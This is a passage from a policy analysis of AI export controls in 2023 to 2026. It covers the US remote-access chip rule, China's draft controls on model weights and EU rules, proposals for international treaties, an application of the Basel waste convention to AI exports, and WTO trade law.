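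Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and there is good evidence against them. BIS's earlier advice and its support for Lawler's bill suggest that it did not think the law covered rentals. Its May 2025 guidance on cloud companies singled out models meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which would have been odd if any majority rental to a Chinese company already needed a licence. BIS has a stronger case for chips shipped after 19 November 2026, because a supplier that knows the conditions in advance can refuse the sale.

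### The exemption for recommendation systems

Online shops and video apps use large numbers of AI chips to choose what each user sees. The licence requirement in section 744.24 does not apply to computing power for a "commercial recommender system", which must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must give BIS details of the customer, the computing power and the checks the supplier has made.

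The exemption covers a business that BIS considers less dangerous, but it will be difficult to enforce. Chips that recommend videos in the evening could train a language model overnight, and BIS would have to detect this from the supplier's paperwork. Katten also notes that a passage in the rule's introduction gives operators who serve these systems 90 days before they need a licence, although the regulation itself exempts them. Courts normally follow the regulation, but Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it.

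### Which countries now need a licence

The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide licence requirement was still law but was not being enforced. A seller can now legally ship advanced chips to most countries without a licence if the buyer has no parent company in an embargoed country and no end-use control applies. The older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 are back in force. These groups cover about 40 countries, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

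The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A shipment to one of them needs a licence whatever its purpose, so even a shipment to a Brazilian data centre used only for video recommendations would need one. BIS considers how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

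Companies with American parents are exempt from this requirement, but their suppliers must report every month who received the chips, which product they bought and how many. The exemption gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a Malaysian competitor, which may have to wait for permission to buy the same server. The exempt companies are still subject to section 744.24 if they rent too much computing power to Chinese customers. The reported drafts were different. The Information had expected an exemption for American-run data centres that blocked users in embargoed countries, and a list of countries that included Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

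For the United Arab Emirates, the rule in substance preserves the July 2026 arrangement with its list of approved buyers, although Holland & Knight counts the country's licence requirement among the new ones. The Legal 500 explains that a shipment is exempt only if the recipient and all the users are on the list, and that BIS presumes it will approve licences for other shipments. Section 744.24 still applies to everyone, so an approved Emirati company would need a licence before renting a large cluster to a Chinese company.

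### Chip factories and model weights

A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. The existing rules presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The new rule removes two ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five added countries. Factories also need a licence to supply restricted chips to any designer that BIS has neither approved nor recognised as authorised. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

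When BIS removed the Diffusion Rule, it also removed ECCN 4E091, so no entry on its control list now covers the weights of frontier models. It also removed the rule under which it claimed authority over weights trained abroad on American chips. An American developer can therefore send weights to a partner in Brazil without a licence, unless an end-use control applies or the Commerce Department sends an is-informed letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. The same partner would need a licence to import the chips to run those weights, unless it had an American parent.

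### Responses from governments and companies

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On the day BIS published the text, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. He said selling China "the other chips" was a good thing, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

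Singapore offered to help with American checks. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the government does not enforce other countries' export controls but knows how local data centres use their chips. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's sales revenue, yet only about 1 percent of the chips stay in the country, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The dispute about Megaspeed's chips continued after an on-site check in June 2025, so one inspection may not be enough to settle such disputes.

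Indonesia's government said it was reviewing the rule and was open to technical talks. Researchers there said in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* that investors might postpone decisions until they knew how licensing would work. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) included no statement from Brazil's government the day after the rule was published. BIS never explained why it included Brazil, which is far from the Southeast Asian smuggling routes. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the most likely reason is a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém.

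Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to the bank CIMB. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that in CIMB's worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. That is a small loss for an economy that grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The government promised to comply and asked Washington to clarify what the rule meant for 117 approved data centre projects.

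John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule. Nvidia had lobbied against it, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Chinese AI companies had tried to reserve computing capacity abroad before the rule arrived. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This figure cannot yet show how much computing power Chinese companies will lose, because delayed contracts may still go ahead once BIS starts issuing licences, and the first deadline is in February.

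SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more models at home and run them abroad. This is plausible, because a company can serve its users from many small clusters, while a large training run needs its chips together. But training at home would require more chips inside China, so the rule could increase demand there for Chinese-made, licensed and smuggled chips.

Enforcement depends on information that host governments often lack. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of buyers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) said that some operators rent out only the building and its power supply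 and may not know who uses the computers inside. Many have also promised their clients confidentiality. Malaysia's planned disclosure rule will cover only chips that fall under US controls. The government does not expect to bring its data centre bill to Parliament until 2027, so the American deadline may pass first.

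## Rules and proposals outside United States law, 2023 to 2026

While the United States was restricting chips to hold back rivals, the European Parliament tried to restrict AI exports to protect people in the importing countries. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, in which people with low ratings for their behaviour receive worse treatment.

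One amendment would have applied the Act to any provider that put an Article 5 system on the market or into service outside the Union, if the provider or its distributor was in the Union. Parliament reasoned that a practice too harmful to fundamental rights to allow in Europe was also unacceptable elsewhere. Under the amendment, a French company could not have sold a social-scoring system to a foreign government, even if that government had asked for it.

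The clause was dropped during negotiations with the member governments. The final Act of 2024 covers providers that supply systems in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there, so the French company may still sell abroad. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* criticised lawmakers for not stopping such sales. The gap between what the Act bans in the EU and what companies may export has since widened, because the EU voted in 2026 to add "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, to the Article 5 bans, according to the law firm MLGTS.

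The export clause would have been simpler to apply than most export controls, because officials would not have had to judge the buyer. But a company might have avoided it by selling through a subsidiary outside the EU. The clause also covered only systems meant for a banned use, so a buyer could still have built a scoring system on a general-purpose model.

### European dual-use controls

The EU controls exports of civilian goods with military uses through a 2021 regulation. National authorities issue the licences, using a common list that largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups. A 2025 revision added some advanced computing chips to the list but no entry for frontier model weights. Making listed software available online to someone outside the EU counts as an export.

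The regulation also has an end-use control that comes close to Parliament's aim. A national authority can require a licence to export an unlisted tool for covert surveillance, such as software that searches intercepted messages for dissidents, if the buyer may use it for repression. A company that knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. But the control does not cover tools for a government that scores its citizens openly, and it depends on the exporter or the authority finding out what the customer intends.

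### China's draft controls on models

China restricts technology exports through a catalogue that its ministries have revised regularly since 2001. They added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies.

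A proposed revision of China's technology export catalogue would ban the export of six technologies and require a licence for 17 others, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订*. The banned technologies would include software that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Companies would need a licence to export certain chip designs and methods of connecting more than 10,000 AI chips.

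They would also need one for the weights, source code and design of a large model that meets any of these tests, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export

The United States used the same compute figure in its AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025, China's commerce ministry condemned that rule as a misuse of export controls and objected to American authority over trade between other countries, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025).

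For now the size test matters more. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese models with the most training compute had used only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, while four models had more than 2 trillion parameters. Many Chinese developers save compute with a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a small part of its weights at a time. Engineers estimate training compute with this formula:

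C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, or fragment of text, and D is the number of tokens in training. One of the four large models is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion weights with 95 billion active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the calculation would be:

6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would need about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations. A compute threshold alone would therefore cover that model but not the one that uses only some of its weights for each token.

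But developers choose how large to make a model, so they could stay just below 2 trillion parameters, and they may not lose much performance by doing so. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times larger, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Only the top-ten test could then cover these smaller models, and it is vague. Rankings for safety, training efficiency or number of uses could all count, and the ministries have not said whose rankings they would accept.

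The draft also bans exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and requires a licence for those trained on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Exceptions apply if the important data is lawfully public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and the developer meets several safeguards. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a company might need a licence to send weights abroad even if the data never left China.

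### What the draft means for open-weight models

A Chinese company's duties would depend on how it serves foreign customers.

| What the company does with a model that meets a test | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Answers requests through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not controlled |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Not controlled |
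| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Licence |

China's draft would control model weights and the technical knowledge behind them, but exempt anything already public. China does not control the kind of remote use for which the US Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a licence.

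An automatic licence would let a company publish as soon as it had registered the export, according to the Global Times article *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This would put little burden on developers at first. But officials would learn of each major release in advance and could later replace the automatic licence with a real review.

Registration has been compulsory since 16 October, although the licensing rules are not yet in force. A company must register before it transfers a listed technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk traces the last requirement to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

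ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The comment period ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal.

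Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The draft may explain only part of this. Alibaba had kept its best model closed earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Developers may also have been responding to officials, who had been discussing limits with companies for months.

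The commerce ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from people who might attack infrastructure. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models and chip design are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. In either case, the importing country has no say in the exporting state's decision. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses using Chinese models now face uncertainty about future releases.

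According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the ministry promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Like the American AI Exports Program, the offer rewards governments for joining one country's group.

### Declarations and company rules

The main international declarations on AI place few demands on exporters. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, more than twenty governments, including the United States and China, agreed that many AI risks are international. Wasil and colleagues note that cooperation since then has focused on defining risks and setting voluntary standards. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. That promise could stop an export, but it applies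 equally to sales to domestic customers.

The UN has mostly encouraged transfers of AI technology. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for development and another on helping countries build their AI capacity. The second calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which is closer to a call for exports than for restrictions. The General Assembly has since created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, neither of which has any power over trade.

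In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made governments less willing to cooperate. The first claim is too broad, since the controls have held back Chinese chip production. Their claim about cooperation is plausible but harder to test.

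In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI. Its drafters say they wrote the principles "at a high level of generality" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The treaty requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy, but it has no licensing or notification rule for exports.

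Companies have set more specific limits of their own. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are in China or another country it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Each rule binds only the company that wrote it, and customers can evade it with false accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns and attributed to Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation.

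Looking for suspicious patterns of use may work better than asking where customers come from. The Business Times cites anonymous people familiar with Z.ai who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. However, the company also faced a shortage of chips.

### Designs for common rules

Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to go beyond declarations, none of which is in place yet. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation to certify countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making chip imports depend on inspection, as the nuclear treaties do for some materials. A simpler option is a suppliers' group like the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of controlled goods and issue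 their own export licences.

| Design | Who decides | What a country gains by complying | How anyone checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certification of countries | An international organisation certifies them, and members restrict trade with the rest | Access to members' markets and chips | Audits of national laws and regulators |
| Suppliers' group | Each supplier government | Members gain some protection against being undercut, and buyers may get licences | Members exchange information |
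| Inspection treaty | An international agency certifies countries, and chip exporters refuse the rest | Chips and a share in the benefits of AI | Chip registry, usage reports and inspections |

#### Certifying countries

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the new organisation would examine whether Brazil, for example, had adequate rules for advanced AI and a regulator able to enforce them. The Brazilian regulator would remain responsible for examining individual companies. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from any country that failed, and could refuse to sell it specialised chips. A country might have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Outsiders would then have trouble finding a member willing to trade with them, much as the Basel Convention restricts trade in hazardous waste with countries that haven't joined it.

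The import ban would be very hard to apply. A shirt looks the same whether or not the factory used AI to plan its production, and soon few goods may be made without AI. Members could instead restrict only AI services and chips, which are easier to identify, but that would be a weaker threat. The plan also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, a body that names countries with poor controls on money laundering. Banks treat those countries with caution even though the task force is not based on a treaty. This works partly because most banks need access to dollars, and an AI organisation would need members with similar economic power.

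#### A suppliers' group

AI chips seem well suited to a suppliers' group. Belfield points out that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few governments could therefore cover almost the whole supply without waiting for a worldwide treaty.

Wassenaar would be poorly suited to coordinating these export controls, because Russia has a veto there and Taiwan is not a member. A new group could include Taiwan and leave Russia out, but its members could still undercut one another unless it revived CoCom's veto over individual sales. The group would also give buyers no reason to support the rules and, like the Diffusion Rule, might push them towards Chinese chips.

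#### Chips in return for inspection

Under Belfield's proposed inspection treaty, a country would first regulate its own developers by requiring them to report large training runs in advance, protect their model weights and submit models for testing. An International AI Agency would check that this regulation worked. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, exporting states would sell advanced chips only to countries the agency had certified.

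Auditors would use a unique number in a registry to follow each chip from owner to owner. They could also send coded questions to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. This method would show that the chip was in use without revealing what it was calculating.

Llerena (2023) notes in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* that nuclear experts have warned against copying their field too closely. An inspector can measure how enriched uranium is, but the same chips can train a translation program or a hacking tool. To address this problem, Belfield uses the size of the training run as a rough measure of danger. A run on the scale he thought possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide.

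Belfield accepts that the plan would be less useful if developers could build dangerous models with less compute, or spread the training over many sites. There are already signs that less compute may be enough. No Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by October 2026, yet Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated network attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that experts could keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. That would keep the rule relevant, but inspectors would have to visit more sites and examine more ordinary commercial work.

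Inspections also depend on powerful states. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors found violations in Iran after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report such violations, but only the UN Security Council can impose UN sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and Iran later reduced its cooperation.

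The Secure Chips Agreement would have the most power over countries such as Malaysia, which import all their advanced chips. It would have much less over the United States, whose companies design the chips, and its power over China would weaken as Huawei's chips improved. The United States and China would each need another reason to admit inspectors. One might be the chance to inspect the other, which is why Washington and Moscow accepted inspections under their nuclear arms treaties. Those inspections continued, with interruptions, from the 1990s until Russia halted them in 2022 and suspended its treaty participation the following year.

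## Applying the waste-trade model to AI exports and foreign data centres

Very little research compares AI exports with the hazardous waste trade. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh look for lessons in agreements on nuclear safety, climate change, trade and public health, and Wasil and colleagues look at security agreements. The comparison below is therefore original and applies the waste rules to an invented case, so its conclusions are tentative.

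### An invented case

Suppose a firm in state A, where companies design advanced chips, wants to place 100,000 of them in state B, which has cheap electricity. It plans to train a frontier model there and sell access to customers in state C. If each chip is as powerful as Nvidia's H100, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40 percent of their peak speed. At $27,000 each, they would cost $2.7 billion.

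Under rules like those of the Basel Convention, the firm would notify B and any transit states, through A's competent authority, before any chips left. One general notification could cover a year of identical shipments. A would allow the export once B and the transit states had agreed in writing. The procedure would work much as it does for drums of solvent, but the contents would be easier to check because a chip has a serial number and a known specification.

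C would have no say under the Basel Convention, which gives rights to exporting, importing and transit states, because it would receive neither chips nor weights. Negotiators could treat the sale of access as an import, but C could not approve millions of requests a day. The standing answers that governments give under the Rotterdam Convention on chemicals would work better. C could give one answer for each AI model, such as allowing its use in hospitals but not in police work.

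The weights raise a different problem because they do not exist when B approves the chips. A factory can test its solvent before shipping it, but nobody can say before training exactly what a model will be able to do. B would therefore have to decide twice, once before the chips arrive and again when the firm wants to run the finished model for customers. If the firm sends a copy of the weights to its headquarters after training, B becomes the exporting state and A the importing state.

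For the first decision, B would need to know who owns and operates the chips, who guards them, and how much power and water they need. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, recommends requiring a full life-cycle assessment before any major expansion of infrastructure. For the second decision, B would need to know how much compute the firm had used, how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it had, and who would get access.

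Firms would resist giving away so much. Wasil and colleagues note that concerns about proprietary information contributed to the rejection of an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The firm could send B the test results without revealing the weights or the training method, but then B would have to trust the testers or hire its own.

Current American law would treat the case differently. If the firm were American and B were Malaysia, the chip supplier would send monthly reports instead of applying for a licence to ship there. But it would need a licence if it knew that Chinese companies would get more than 12 million TPP, which is less than 1 percent of this cluster. Neither B's government nor C's would have a formal vote on that licence.

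When the servers wear out, the Basel Convention's own rules on electronic waste apply. If A were the United States, which is not a party to the convention, B could not send the old servers back without a separate agreement.

### If A, B or C stays outside

If an AI treaty copied Basel's ban on trade with non-parties, the effect would depend on who had stayed out.

If B joined and A did not, B would have to turn the chips away. B would lose the data centre, and the firm could build it in another country that had not joined. B would therefore have little reason to join before A did. The waste treaty could work without the United States because most other rich countries joined. That would be harder with AI chips, because American companies design most of them.

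If B were outside the treaty, A would have to stop the shipment. B would then have a strong reason to join, at least until it could buy similar chips from a supplier outside the treaty. Belfield's plan to trade chips for inspections relies on the same incentive.

If C were outside the agreement, the firm would have to block C's customers, who could evade the block by opening accounts in another country or buying access through a reseller. The Stockholm Convention offers a less drastic option. Taoufiq-Cailliau's *Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions* explains that a party may export some listed pollutants to a non-party that certifies each year how it will use them and promises to limit their release. C could similarly certify that it would prosecute anyone who used the model to attack other countries. But a government that sponsors such attacks would sign anyway, so A would also need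 a way to suspend access.

A and B could also make a separate agreement, as the Basel Convention allows. This would be a large loophole if they kept the terms private, as with the Abu Dhabi campus, because no other government could tell whether the safeguards met a common standard.

### Which Basel rules would work

| Basel rule | Chips | Model weights | Remote access | Data centre abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
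| Definition by list | Good fit, with frequent updates | Possible, but soon out of date | List the service, not each request | Count the total computing power |
| Notification | Before shipment | Before transfer or publication | Once for each service | Before building, and when the use changes |
| Consent | Importing state | Works for private transfers only | Standing answer from the customer's state | Host state, renewed regularly |
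| Duty to refuse | Good fit | Good fit until the weights are out | Good fit, since the provider can cut users off | Weak once the chips arrive |
| No trade with non-parties | Strong while suppliers are few | Weak | Easy to evade | Strong while suppliers are few |
| Take-back | Possible, but the host will resist | Impossible | Close the account | Chips can return, copied weights can't |
| Liability | Little use, since chips rarely cause the harm | Hard to trace after copying | Developer or user | Operator, for poor security |

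#### Lists

An AI treaty could copy Basel's presumption that a listed item is dangerous. It would list every model above a certain amount of training compute and exempt a model if its developer showed that it lacked dangerous abilities. This would spare large but harmless models, such as one that only predicts the weather. The developer of a general-purpose model would find this harder to show, because failing to make the model write a cyberattack does not prove that nobody else will succeed. The list would also miss small but dangerous models unless governments could add their own categories, as they can under Basel.

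Another difficulty is that Basel's parties normally meet every two years. If the computing power of the chips sold keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will grow about sixfold between meetings. The parties would have to let a technical committee change the numbers.

The Rotterdam Convention requires shipping documents to show a listed chemical's customs code if the chemical has its own code. This simple rule is worth copying. A separate code for AI servers would make it easier to compare one country's recorded exports with another's imports, and harder to explain away gaps like the one between Malaysia and China.

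#### The duty to refuse

Basel requires exporting countries to refuse a shipment that the importer would handle badly. This duty would carry over best to AI, because it does not depend on the importer's judgment or honesty. An AI treaty could also define safe handling more precisely than Basel does, starting with the Diffusion Rule's standards for guards, audits and network connections.

A government with unwanted waste, however, is likely to approve too many exports, whereas one with advanced chips may approve a doubtful sale to a friendly country and refuse a safe one to a competitor. A written explanation for each refusal would help. The treaty could also adapt Rotterdam's rule against protectionism, so that A could refuse to export a model as too dangerous only if it also restricted the model at home.

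#### Take-back

The exporting country takes back waste because nobody else wants it. Taking back the chips would punish B, which would lose a working data centre. B could refuse, and A could do little except stop sending spare parts and new chips. The Basel Convention allows 30 or 90 days for a return, but the firm could send a two-terabyte model out of the country in under half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

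#### Liability

Suppose a user in C uses the model to hack into a hospital's computers in a fourth state, D. The hospital could sue the user, the developer in A or the operator in B. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), researchers have paid much less attention to compensating for AI harm than to preventing it, particularly when the harm crosses borders.

Under Basel's liability protocol, responsibility for waste passes to whoever takes possession of it. This rule suits waste better than AI models, because the developer keeps the weights while people in other countries use them. It would make more sense to hold the developer responsible for as long as it controls the service. Once the weights are published, neither possession nor control would identify anyone to sue, except perhaps the developer that chose to publish them.

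Basel also lets importing and transit states require insurance, a bond or another guarantee. B could require the firm to deposit money for dismantling the servers. A deposit large enough to cover a worldwide cyberattack would be much harder to arrange, because one flaw could harm thousands of organisations at once.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Yang found that some countries want waste, so the most obvious objection to the comparison, that countries want AI but not waste, is overstated. Countries do generally want AI more, however, and this changes what importers need from a treaty. An importing country will usually welcome a data centre, so a right to refuse one matters less to it than a reliable supply.

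If A cut off access to the model, few customers could build a replacement, because the cost of leading models grows two to three and a half times a year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. An AI treaty might therefore require A to give notice before cutting off a lawful customer, with an exception for emergencies. The United States would hardly have accepted such a duty in June 2026, when it gave Anthropic 90 minutes. To use the exception, it would have had to show that the danger was urgent.

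A more serious difference is that much of the harm from AI may fall on states like D, which have no part in the trade. Basel gives them little protection. If an accident during shipment or disposal threatens other states, the parties must inform them immediately. A party that thinks a shipment may affect its environment can ask for copies of the notices to go to the secretariat, but it cannot stop the shipment.

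An attacker could also harm D with fewer than 100,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. Giving D a veto is unrealistic, because every state would then have one and A's rivals could block all of A's exports. The parties would have to agree on minimum safeguards that A, B and C could not waive, much as the mercury treaty limits the uses an importer may approve. They could more easily agree to give prompt warnings about accidents.

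Take-back does not work for weights because they can be copied, and for open-weight models national consent does not work either. If B allows the firm to publish its model, people in C can download it even if C has refused. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* is a closer model than Basel in one respect, because it covers seeds, which also multiply. Gupta notes in *Advance Informed Agreement* that governments adopted the protocol despite continuing disagreements about the harms of modified organisms. They could agree on who should decide without first settling those disagreements. But a modified crop usually takes years to spread to a neighbouring country, which leaves time for each government to decide. For open weights, a decision must come before publication to be useful, and it belongs to the state with authority over the developer or to a group of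 states acting together.

Remote access has no shipment to inspect, but officials can instead inspect the data centre, its customer records and its electricity use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes research into mechanisms built into chips that would verify where the chips are and whether they are training a model or running one. The proposal also includes remote limits on how people use the chips. B might accept location checks but would have good reason to worry about a remote switch that A could also use in a trade dispute.

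The comparison fails when A's purpose is to hold C back, because C's agreement to receive the technology gives A no reassurance. Basel's procedures could still govern trade between A and B, for example through checks on who uses the data centre, but not A's decision about C. The procedures fit better when all three governments want to prevent the same thing, such as theft of the weights or attacks by criminals.

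### What trade law allows

If a country belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), its export restrictions must also comply with WTO agreements. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, forbids members to restrict exports through quotas, licences or similar measures, though it allows duties and taxes. If A's officials can refuse a licence to ship chips to B, the licence requirement breaks this rule unless an exception applies. A requirement to notify B, or a licence that officials grant automatically, is much less likely to break it.

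Article XX contains an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection of domestic companies. A rule against sending poisonous waste to a country that can't treat it is a natural candidate for this exception. Most parties to the waste and chemicals treaties are also WTO members, according to Taoufiq-Cailliau, and nobody appears to have challenged Basel's trade restrictions at the WTO.

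An AI restriction would be harder to defend under Article XX. A would need evidence that the chips or the model created a real danger and that milder measures would not be enough. If A let its own public use the model freely, its refusal to supply C would look more like discrimination than protection. It is also uncertain how far a government may rely on this exception to protect people in other countries. Holding back a rival's economy is not a health measure, so a government with that aim would need the security exception in Article XXI.

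Under Article XXI(b), a WTO member may take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The article lists three situations: nuclear materials, trade in arms or in other goods that supply a military, and war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country may decide for itself whether the exception applies. Trade Law Daily (2024) reports that WTO panels have rejected this view. According to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, the United States lost four cases in December 2022, all over tariffs on steel and aluminium.

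The United States would have a better case for its chip controls, because armies use AI chips and the exception covers goods that supply a military indirectly. Refusing chips to a Chinese online shop would be harder to justify. BIS would probably answer that it can't tell which Chinese companies pass chips to the army. A panel could reasonably accept that argument for a large cluster of chips but doubt it for a small one.

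Remote access and rented computing power are services, which come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its Articles XIV and XIV *bis* contain general and security exceptions much like those in the GATT. But the GATS has no direct equivalent of the GATT's ban on export restrictions, since it mainly concerns how a country treats foreign services and suppliers. A therefore probably has more freedom to deny C access to a model than to deny B the chips. It is unclear which agreement covers model weights, because WTO members have not settled whether a file sent over a network is a good or a service.

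China challenged the US chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022. It based its claims on Article XI and other parts of the GATT, on the GATS, and on agreements about investment and intellectual property, according to the US trade office's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* (USTR). *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) links the controls to the CHIPS Act, but that was a subsidy law, and BIS had imposed the controls under export law.

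A WTO dispute begins with consultations, and China may ask for a panel of judges if those fail. Taiwan asked to join the consultations, pointing to its companies' 26 percent share of the world's semiconductor revenue. USTR replied in February 2023, reserving the American position on national security. It still lists the dispute as pending and records no panel. In its statement on the remote-access rule, published by Global Times, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security but did not mention the WTO.

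Even if China won at the WTO, it might gain little. The loser can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States has blocked new appointments. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes a six-year blockade. In early 2026 the United States appealed to the empty body in a case China had brought over clean-energy tax credits (EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026)). The appeal stopped WTO members from adopting the panel's ruling, and the United States could do the same with a ruling on chips.
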